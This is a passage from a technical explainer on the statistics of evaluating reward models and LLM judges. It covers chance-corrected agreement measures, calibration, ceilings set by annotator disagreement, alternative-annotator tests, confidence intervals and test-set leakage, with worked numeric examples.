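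Chance adds a lot to agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Developers often grade responses with a rubric, a list of yes/no questions such as whether an answer contains dangerous advice. If the true answer is "no" 90 percent of the time, a rater who always writes "no" agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time. Chance agreement is also 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is exactly 0.

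In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used language models to check whether medical chatbots had advised patients to get laboratory tests or see a specialist. Nearly every verdict was "no". Two of the models gave the same verdict on 97.6 percent of answers, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.000. Another two agreed slightly less often, on 96.2 percent, but had a kappa of 0.375 because they also agreed on some of the rare "yes" verdicts.

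### When one label is rare

Skewed labels can also make kappa low even when the raters mostly agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials as randomising either individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 48 of the trials, or 84 percent, yet kappa was 0.04.

The paper recommends Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With K categories, and π(k) for the share of all the raters' labels that fall in category k,

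chance agreement for AC1 = [sum of π(k) × (1 − π(k))] / (K − 1)

For two categories, AC1's chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of labels in one category. It is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the labels become more skewed. In the trials, 94 percent of all labels were "individual", so chance agreement was about 0.89 for kappa and 0.11 for AC1. Agreement averaged over pairs of evaluators was also about 0.89, so kappa is near zero and AC1 is 0.88.

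Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items. It can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. He et al. use it because marks of 4 and 5 for a code summary differ less than marks of 1 and 5. But for two raters and plain categories, alpha is almost the same as kappa, so it doesn't remove the paradox. The next table compares the measures on 100 invented yes/no answers, with the same 90 percent agreement in every row.

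| Rater compared with a human | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Only the human says "yes" | Only the rater says "yes" | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Yes" is rare, and the rater finds half | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| "Yes" is rare, and the rater always says "no" | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

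AC1 is slightly higher for the rater who never finds a "yes" than for the one who finds half of them. This makes Zec and colleagues' advice to always prefer AC1 hard to accept, especially for a rubric question about dangerous advice, where the rare answer is the one that matters. In their data, one evaluator never chose "community". The other two chose it four and six times, but only once for the same trial. The evaluators mostly gave the same label, as AC1 indicates, but could not reliably identify the rare kind of trial, as kappa indicates.

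Verbal labels such as "substantial agreement", which statisticians devised for kappa, do not apply to AC1, as the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. Reporting the match rates for "yes" and "no" separately, or their average, called balanced accuracy, is safer. A rater who always says "no" has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, scored 4,134 chatbot replies for whether reassurance had crowded out useful advice. On the yes/no version of that question, the two authors' scores had an AC1 of 0.896 and a balanced accuracy of 0.823.

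### Twenty-one judges and a gap of 38 points

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison of raw agreement with kappa, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models used as judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points, averaging 38.6. A judge with 85 percent agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement and recommends reporting kappa as the main figure.

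Chance explains only about half of it. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, while kappa includes "tie" as a third label, with chance agreement of about one third. If 85 percent were the agreement on all three labels, kappa would be

(0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.78

With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.48, or 65 percent. Counting ties in one measure but not the other therefore accounts for about 20 of the 37 points between 85 percent and 0.48, and the correction for chance accounts for about 17. The split is approximate because chance agreement is only roughly one third. Zheng and colleagues' older figures for GPT-4 fit this calculation well: 66 percent with ties gives a kappa of about 0.49, and 85 percent without ties gives 0.70.

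RewardBench has no human ties, and the average gap between the judges' percent agreement and their kappa was only about 10 points. With two options in random order, chance agreement should be 50 percent, which makes kappa 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. The gap should then equal the share of mismatches, 1 − p_o. The judges disagreed with 8.8 percent of the labels on average, which accounts for most of the gap. A reward model with 90 percent agreement on pairs without ties should therefore have a kappa near 0.80, and applying the larger MT-Bench gap would greatly understate it.

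Kappa is informative here only if the order of the responses is random. The usual software for testing judges on RewardBench puts the preferred response first in every pair, so the first response is always the correct choice. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first response, and kappa is 0 for every judge. Norman and colleagues had predicted such useless values, but when they randomised the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

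Neither measure corrects for an easy test. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same raw agreement on MT-Bench, 84.1 and 84.8 percent, but they scored 66.4 and 95.6 percent on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

### The size of the margin

A reward model loses one match whether it scores the response annotators rejected 0.01 or 20 above the one they preferred. Agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 are the same in both cases, but log loss, which is the Bradley–Terry training loss averaged over the test pairs, is higher for the larger error. Suppose two models each match 540 of the 600 labels, and each model's margin is the same size on every pair.

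| Model | Margin | Predicted chance that its choice matches | Loss on a match | Loss on a mismatch | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 2.305 | 0.33 |
| B | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.60 |

Model B is overconfident. Its margins imply one or two mismatches in 600 pairs, but it has 60. A model that gave each response in every pair a 50 percent chance would have a log loss of 0.69, and B's is only slightly lower. With a margin of 7 on every pair, B's log loss would be higher than 0.69.

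Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Model A's error is zero and Model B's is nearly 10 percentage points. The pairs must enter the calculation in both orders, as in *RewardUQ*. If the preferred response always came first, the observed frequency would be 100 percent in every bin, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident.

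A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing easy pairs from hard ones. A third model could predict 98 percent on half of the pairs and 82 percent on the other half, and be right exactly that often. Its agreement rate would also be 90 percent and its calibration error zero, but its log loss would be 0.28. Unlike model A's predictions, its predictions could be used to choose which pairs to send to a person.

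B's fault is easily repaired by dividing all its scores by 2.7, which turns it into A. *WildReward* (2026) fits a scale and an offset on half of its test data, and on the other half the resulting confidence is off by less than 3 percentage points on average. Rescaling the scores doesn't change agreement or best-of-n choices, but it does affect reinforcement learning. Multiplying every score by 2.7 has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength β by 2.7, so a team that replaced A with B and kept the same β would let the policy move further from the starting model.

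*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares reward models on RewardBench 2 and finds that models that order responses well also tend to be well calibrated, though the correlation is imperfect.

When annotators also record how strong their preference is, researchers can check whether large margins go with strong preferences. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on Nvidia's seven-level labels, which run from −3 to +3. Their method divides the range of possible margins into seven intervals and learns the boundaries together with the scores, so a large margin predicts a "much better" label and a margin near zero predicts a tie. On RewardBench, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way made 282 ordering errors, compared with 433 for the same model trained with the standard loss. The average margin on errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, and the largest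 fell from about 20 to below 2.5.

The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement in ordering, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret. Dividing the standard model's scores by eight would reduce its average error margin to 0.48 without correcting any pairs. Log loss would be a fairer comparison because it also accounts for the confidence lost on correct pairs. The training schedule may have mattered too, since all the models were trained for eight passes over the data, whereas Nvidia's team stopped after one.

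Predicting the strength of a preference was much harder than predicting its direction. The new model's prediction was within one level of the human label on about 85 percent of validation pairs and 72.5 percent of 448 test pairs. It matched the label exactly on 29.7 percent of the test pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted boundaries to already trained reward models that had used strength labels in simpler ways, and the best of these came within one level on 48.7 percent of the test pairs.

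## How far disagreement among annotators limits a model

When two people label the same preference pairs, they disagree on some of them, and no model can match both labels on those pairs. But Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. They found the opposite claim in published papers, university lectures and online posts. By that claim, if annotators agree with each other on 73 percent of pairs, no model can agree with them on more than 73 percent, and the invented reward model could match 540 of its 600 labels only if annotators agreed with each other at least 90 percent of the time.

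The argument treats the model as one more annotator. When two annotators disagree, either may have made the unusual choice. A good model can always make the usual choice, and then it disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator made the unusual one.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Imagine that everyone in a large pool of annotators labelled one pair. Let m be the share who choose the more popular response, so that m lies between 0.5 (an even split) and 1 (a unanimous choice). Two annotators drawn at random both choose the popular response with probability m² and both choose the other one with probability (1 − m)². They therefore agree with probability

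m² + (1 − m)²

A model matches a single annotator's label most often by choosing the response that most annotators prefer. Its chance of a match is then m, the share of annotators who prefer that response. If m is 0.8, two annotators agree with each other 68 percent of the time, but the model matches each of them 80 percent of the time.

For a whole test set, let A be the inter-annotator agreement, averaged over the pairs, and let C be the average of m. C is the ceiling, the highest agreement rate any model could expect on single labels. It is never below A, because on every pair

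m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (1 − m)(2m − 1)

and neither factor on the right can be negative. C equals A only if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on all the others.

To find how far C can rise above A, rewrite the agreement on one pair as [1 + (2m − 1)²]/2. The average of (2m − 1)² over the test set is then 2A − 1. The average of a quantity is never larger than the square root of the average of its square, so the average of 2m − 1 is at most √(2A − 1). This gives

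A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The upper end applies when m is the same on every pair. When the two options appear in random order, the annotators' kappa (κ) equals 2A − 1, so the upper end is (1 + √κ)/2.

If two annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, the highest agreement a model can reach with an annotator depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If annotators are unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 54 percent, a model can match an annotator on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 73 percent of pairs. If instead about 84 percent of annotators prefer the same response on every pair, a model can reach about 84 percent.

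Using the majority label of three annotators in the test set widens the range. If m is 0.84 on every pair, the majority matches the popular response about 93 percent of the time. If all the disagreement is instead on coin-flip pairs, the majority on those pairs is still a coin flip, so the figure stays at 73 percent.

| Inter-annotator agreement | Ceiling if disagreement comes from coin-flip pairs | Ceiling if disagreement is spread evenly | The same, against the majority of three |
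|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 82% | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

By the same formula, a model's expected agreement with fresh single labels can reach 90 percent only if annotators agree with each other on at least 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of the test pairs. If each label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, about 69 percent is enough. If a team reports 90 percent on single labels but its annotators agree on only 73 percent of pairs, the two figures can't describe the same pairs and the same kind of label. The team may have measured human agreement on all its pairs and the model's agreement only on the pairs left after filtering.

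Richie and colleagues demonstrated the gap between C and A in simulations. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, with probabilities that depended on a single number for each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the 1,000 labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.16. With balanced classes, those values correspond to about 68 and 58 percent agreement, and the maximum under the formula is 70 percent. The model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other when their thresholds differed, because it learned a compromise between them. It could agree with them less than they agreed with each other when it lacked information they relied on. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that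 agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed among themselves.

### When the formula applies

The derivation assumes that annotators label independently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65 to 80 percent of summary comparisons when they worked alone, depending on difficulty, and on about 95 percent after discussing them. The 95 percent figure can't be used in the formula because researchers who discussed a pair no longer chose independently.

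The annotators who supply the test labels must also come from the same pool as those whose agreement the team measured, because that measurement may not apply to annotators from a different pool.

Finally, the ceiling holds only if the model has no information about who labelled a pair. DeepMind's reward model received the written opinion of the person whose choice it was predicting, so it could score the same statement differently for different people and exceed the ceiling. A model might also get such information unintentionally. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts, and a prompt's style or topic could reveal something about the person who chose between the responses.

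If one person labels every pair, the ceiling depends on how often they would make the same choice on a second reading, not on how often other people agree with them. The same formula applies, with this self-agreement in place of A. If someone repeats 90 percent of their choices, the ceiling is between 90 and 95 percent. If one person labelled all 3,000 pairs in the invented example, the reward model's 90 percent would require that person to repeat at least 82 percent of their choices. A colleague might still disagree with a third of that person's choices. To measure self-agreement, a team has to wait until the annotator has forgotten their first answers, or memory will inflate the result.

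### A "practical upper bound" of 71.4 percent

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the common argument to interpret its results. The researchers collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports that language models had written from web searches. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, labelled each pair, and the majority decided the final label. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each query, because a model learns little from pairs with an obvious winner.

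The experts agreed on 71.4 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.428, and were unanimous on 57.8 percent of pairs. Lv and colleagues call 71.4 percent "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. Their system writes a list of weighted criteria for each query, and a second language model scores both reports against the list. The system picked the preferred report in 65.68 percent of held-out pairs. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limited ability.

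The formula gives a ceiling of 71.4 to about 83 percent for single labels. But Lv and colleagues tested against majority labels, for which the ceiling could be as high as 92 percent. Ambiguity would explain about 29 of the 34 points by which the system fell short of perfect agreement if the ceiling were 71.4 percent, but only 8 if it were 92 percent. The second case would leave about 26 points for a better model to gain.

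The share of pairs on which three annotators are unanimous doesn't show whether disagreement comes from coin-flip pairs or is spread evenly, because it can be calculated from the rate at which two annotators agree. If m is the probability that an annotator picks the less popular response in a pair, three annotators are unanimous with probability 1 − 3m(1 − m), and two agree with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m), so both rates depend only on the average of m(1 − m) across pairs. A fourth label would help, because about 21 percent of all pairs would split two against two if the disagreement came from coin-flip pairs, compared with about 12 percent if it were spread evenly. The experts' kappa varied by topic, from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, which rules out a perfectly even spread but doesn't show how uneven it was within each topic.

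In OpenAI's summary data, a single annotator matched a researcher's choice 72 percent of the time, and annotators matched each other at the same rate. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three annotators, agreement with the researcher rose to 77 percent. If all the disagreement had come from pairs of summaries where annotators chose as if by coin flip, combining three labels would have left the rate at 72 percent. If every pair had been equally likely to produce disagreement, the rate would have risen to 78 percent. The measured 77 percent is much closer to the second case, which suggests that a model could have matched 80 percent or more of individual annotators' labels. This estimate is rough because it treats researchers and annotators as one pool and uses only the pairs with enough repeated labels.

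### How often annotators agree

Agreement was low in the earliest work on language models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that they agreed with one another on only about 60 percent of choices among four texts, where guessing would give 25 percent. They noted that this made it hard to check the quality of the labels they were buying.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, screening them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. These annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group, who had not been screened and had labelled none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. The screening may have selected for good judgment, but the screened group did not agree more often than the unscreened one.

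The annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, were university students who judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Before choosing, they saw a list of features that a good answer to the prompt might have, which probably made their judgments more alike.

| Work | Annotators and task | Inter-annotator agreement | Ceiling on single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired annotators, summaries | 72% | 72–83% |
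| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, summaries | 73% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators, general requests | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators, general requests | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| *RMB* | Students, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts, research reports | 71.4% | 71–83% |

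The last column applies the formula and assumes a choice between two responses with no ties. A model could reach 90 percent agreement with single annotators only on the harmlessness labels. Zheng and colleagues measured 81 percent agreement between annotators on MT-Bench without ties, just short of the 82 percent needed.

Agreement is lower still for many other kinds of output. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured Krippendorff's alpha on 20 datasets. It was 0.28 on MultiPref, 0.12 on two datasets of image preferences, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for one dataset of synthetic speech. If a dataset had two equally common options, an alpha of 0.12 would mean that two annotators agreed 56 percent of the time, and no model could match more than 67 percent of individual labels on average.

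Ties explain some of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the rest, and agreement among the other five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.83. A labelling tool that forbids ties would force a choice on these pairs, and some of those choices would be close to random.

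### Agreement and being right

If one response in each pair really is better, inter-annotator agreement also limits how often annotators can be right. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a simple bound for a large group of annotators. Let p be their average accuracy, the share of pairs on which they choose the truly better response. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so A is at least the probability that both are right. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, that probability averages at least p². Therefore

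p ≤ √A

With 73 percent agreement, the average annotator is right at most 85 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues also show that agreement with a majority label understates a model's accuracy if, on the pairs where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error. A reward model that meets this condition and matches 90 percent of majority labels is right at least 90 percent of the time, which is better than the average annotator in a group with 73 percent agreement. But a reward model learns from these annotators, so it may well fail the condition by repeating errors that most of them share.

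### Carelessness, unclear rules and taste

The ceiling depends only on how people vote. A 60 to 40 split has the same effect on it whether the minority clicked the wrong button, read the guidelines differently or prefer another style, although these causes have very different consequences for the model's users.

Carelessness does the least harm. Suppose everyone would prefer response A on reflection, but one label in ten is a mistake. The reward model still learns to score A higher, but by a smaller margin of about 2.2, which corresponds to nine-to-one odds. It could order every pair correctly and still agree with only 90 percent of the test labels, because they contain mistakes too.

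Unclear guidelines produce errors that more labels can't remove. In Nvidia's example of the lettered list, one response had both the wrong format and factual mistakes. If each response had one of these flaws instead, annotators without a written order of priorities would have to invent their own. If 60 percent put the facts first, the model learns to favour the accurate response by a small reward margin of about 0.4. This margin reflects an average of two rules, and the developer never chose that average. Asking more people would only measure the 60 percent more precisely, while a clearer guideline could make the choice nearly unanimous.

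When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, rewriting the guidelines doesn't make the minority wrong. Some people like a warm, chatty answer and others want two plain sentences. A reward model that gives each response a single score, with no information about who is asking, ranks the two answers the same way for everyone. If 60 percent of people prefer the chatty answer, best-of-n sampling returns it whenever the choice is between the two, and the other 40 percent don't get the answer they prefer.

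A reward model that gives each response a single score may not be able to reach the ceiling. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Predicting the majority choice on every pair would match 67 percent of individual choices, which is the ceiling, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best scores follow the majority on two of the three pairs and match 56 percent of individual choices.

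Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recommend that teams choose between two approaches before collecting data. Under the prescriptive approach, the guidelines set one standard and discourage personal views, so any disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Under the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, and their disagreement is part of what the team wants to learn about. Many datasets don't clearly follow either approach, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a split vote reflects a mistake, a gap in the guidelines or a difference of opinion. Preference data for a general assistant often has this problem, because the guidelines may rank accuracy above formatting but leave tone to the annotator.

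Repeated labels from the same person help separate the causes of disagreement. If people repeat 95 percent of their own choices but agree with each other on only 70 percent, carelessness explains little of the disagreement. A team can then discuss some of the disputed pairs with the annotators. If the annotators agree once they share a rule, the guidelines were unclear. Agreement at OpenAI rose to 95 percent after discussion, which suggests that unclear guidelines caused many of the disputes, although people may also have given way to a confident colleague.

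### Training on disputed pairs

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used OpenAI's summary data to test leaving disputed pairs, which may carry little information, out of training. In one pair, 11 annotators chose each summary. In another, all 22 chose the same one, which Gooding and Mansoor attribute to a clear difference in quality.

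Researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, using only pairs with more than one label. One set had the highest agreement among annotators, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was a random sample. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter network on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs drawn at random. The network trained on the balanced range learned fastest and reached the highest rate of agreement with the test labels. The network trained on the lowest-agreement set learned slowest and ended with a much lower rate than the others.

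They then compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
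| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The network learned to recognise factual consistency from pairs with high agreement, while the balanced set worked better for coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. A team that keeps only unanimous pairs may therefore get a reward model that recognises obvious faults but misses subtler differences.

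The researchers also trained a small summariser with each reward model and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with reference summaries. The balanced set gave the best results before the summariser began to overfit, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The reward model trained on unanimous or nearly unanimous pairs did well on the test pairs, but training the summariser with it did not improve two of the three overlap measures. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and the random set was similar to the balanced one because few pairs had many labels. The study is good evidence against training only on disputed pairs, but weaker evidence that a balanced set is better than a random one.

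Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had also found earlier that labels the annotator had little confidence in were less useful than the others, but still better to include than to omit. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Nvidia did benefit from removing the pairs its annotators disagreed on most, but it tested its reward models on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner.

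### Comparing a model with one annotator

A ceiling shows how well a model could do, but a team often needs to know whether a model can replace one of its annotators. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four people labelled each pair and the researchers compared each person with the rest. People scored 67.0 percent on average and the best automatic method scored 67.4 percent. That method did as well as a typical annotator, even though its score looks poor by itself.

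Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They designed it for language models used as judges, but it works for any model that outputs a label, including a reward model that picks the higher-scoring response. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
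2. Count the items on which the model's share was at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's was at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's count is significantly higher than the person's after subtracting an allowance, ε, from the person's. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
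4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests so that chance wins don't accumulate.
5. Calculate the share of annotators whom the model beat. The model passes if this is at least half.

Suppose three annotators label 100 preference pairs, and the team compares the model with the first annotator by how well each matches the other two. On 30 pairs the other two disagree, so the model and the first annotator each match one of them and tie. On the other 70, only the model matches them 12 times, only the first annotator matches them 6 times, and the two tie 52 times. The model therefore did at least as well as the annotator on 94 pairs, and the annotator did at least as well as the model on 88. This lead of 6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance. If the test gives the model an allowance of 10 points, the lead becomes 16 points, or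 3.8 standard errors, and the model counts as beating this annotator. The allowance decides the result, and it also lets a model pass that is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets by comparing each model with one annotator at a time, using the remaining annotators' labels as the standard. With simple prompts, none passed on a sample of MT-Bench comparisons, where experts agreed 66 percent of the time with ties included. GPT-4o matched 68 percent of the majority labels there but did not significantly beat a single expert. Disagreement makes the test harder to pass because it makes the standard noisy. Each comparison in this sample also had only about two labels, so leaving one person out usually left a single label as the standard. A model can therefore fail because it is bad, or because the labels are too few or too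 inconsistent to show whether it is good.

Calderon and colleagues also proved that a judge that always gives the majority label does best on their measure, so a model that faithfully represented a minority's taste would do badly.

The test works best when the same people label many items, but crowdworkers often label only a few each. In such cases, Omar and colleagues draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. A model passes if the results show, with 95 percent confidence, that disagreement rises by less than 10 percent.

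On MultiPref, replacing one in three human labels with the choices of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement, measured by alpha, from 0.28 to 0.33, while using Llama 3.1 8B's choices lowered it to 0.12. Gemini's choices were closer to the annotators' shared preferences than a typical annotator's were, which would be impossible if disagreement among annotators set a ceiling for models, as is commonly argued. Across all 20 datasets, with the default prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 cases and raised agreement in 49 of those.

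Passing the test means little when annotators barely agree, because replacing one near-random label with another changes almost nothing. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once alpha among the human annotators fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only for data with an alpha of at least 0.2. They also simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest that teams who want a model to represent both groups run the test separately within each.

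## What a held-out test can establish

The hypothetical reward model matched the human label on 540 of 600 held-out pairs. Another 600 pairs collected in the same way would probably give a slightly different count, so 90 percent is an estimate of how often the model agrees with annotators on such pairs. A confidence interval can show how precise that estimate is, but not how the model would do on other kinds of pairs, such as those with unfamiliar prompts or responses from a newer language model.

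### How precise 540 out of 600 is

Let p be the rate the model would reach over an unlimited supply of such pairs. In a sample of n independent pairs, the observed rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The Wilson interval, a common 95 percent interval for proportions, contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/600)

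Squaring both sides gives a quadratic, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval: 87.3 and 92.2 percent.

But the 600 pairs come from only 200 prompts, so they aren't independent. A reward model that handles a question about tax law poorly will probably misrank more than one pair of answers to it. With three pairs per prompt, and a correlation of ρ between matches on the same prompt, the variance of the observed rate grows by a factor of 1 + 2ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.6, and the 600 pairs carry as much information as 375 independent ones. The interval widens to between 86.5 and 92.6 percent, about 3 points on either side.

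With a correlation of 0.3, which isn't extreme, the model gets both of two pairs from the same prompt wrong 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if its mismatches were independent. In the worst case, all 60 mismatches fall on 20 prompts, and the test is only as informative as 200 independent pairs.

The team can use a cluster bootstrap to account for the clustering without guessing ρ. It draws 200 prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, keeps all three pairs each time a prompt is drawn, and recalculates the agreement rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval for the agreement rate. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) resamples whole questions in this way to check how stable its ranking of 18 language models is.

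Labels can also cluster by annotator, and large clusters matter even when the correlation is small. If ten people each labelled 60 of the test pairs, a correlation of 0.02 within each person's labels would multiply the variance by 1 + 59 × 0.02, or 2.18, and reduce the effective sample to about 275 pairs. In other cases the effect of clustering can be negligible. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a study of what people reward in AI responses, resampled participants and found a standard error of 0.4 points on 17,908 pairs, compared with the 0.37 that independent pairs would have given.

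### A two-point lead over a rival

Suppose a second reward model matches 528 of the same 600 labels, or 88 percent. The two models' intervals overlap, but comparing the intervals ignores that both models were tested on the same pairs. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one model matched the label. Say there are 60 such pairs, and the first model matched the label on 36 and the second on 24.

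If the models were equally good, each of the 60 pairs would be a coin flip. The first model would win 30 on average, with a standard deviation of √60/2, or about 3.9. Its 36 wins are 1.55 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 (0.155 by an exact calculation). Equally good models would therefore show a lead at least this large, in either direction, in at least one test in nine.

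The same two-point lead would be convincing if the models had disagreed on only 12 pairs and the first had matched the annotators on all 12, which would give a p-value of 0.0005. Two agreement rates alone don't show whether a lead is real, so developers who compare reward models should also publish how often the models disagreed. If two models disagree on 10 percent of pairs, a test needs about 2,000 independent pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point lead.

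### Leaks, selection and filtering

These calculations assume that the test is fair, which it isn't if the same prompts also appear in training. The invented team avoided this by splitting its data by prompt. If it had instead picked 600 of the 3,000 pairs at random, about 96 percent of the test pairs would have shared a prompt with at least one training pair, and the network could have learned the right answer to a test question during training. The problem is worse when the same response appears in several pairs, as was the case for each of the six statements DeepMind had per question. Splitting by prompt still misses reworded copies, which is why DeepMind held out whole topics.

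Choosing a checkpoint on the test set also inflates the result, because the top score is partly due to luck. Suppose a team saves ten equally good checkpoints, any two of which differ on 6 percent of the pairs. The highest of their ten scores will exceed their true agreement rate by about 1.1 points on average. Choosing the checkpoint on a validation set and using the test set only once avoids this.

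Filtering can change the agreement rate much more. Suppose annotators would dispute 100 of the 600 test pairs, and the reward model matches 60 of those labels and 480 of the other 500. If the team drops the disputed pairs, the agreement rate rises from 90 to 96 percent without any change to the model. Real filters are often stricter. Nvidia discarded nearly 30 percent of its tasks before finalizing its dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven public preference datasets. From Reddit they kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. In PRISM, where people ranked four responses, they used only the best and the worst to predict preferences. Such filtering makes sense for finding out what people like, but an agreement rate measured on the remaining pairs leaves out the close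 calls.

The discarded pairs are also the ones on which reward models tend to do worst. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings matched human ratings less closely where annotators disagreed, and that reward models gave clearly different scores to responses people rated about equally good. A team that removes disputed pairs from its test set won't see either fault. It can filter its training data as it likes, but it should report agreement on the unfiltered test pairs as well.

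### What the average hides

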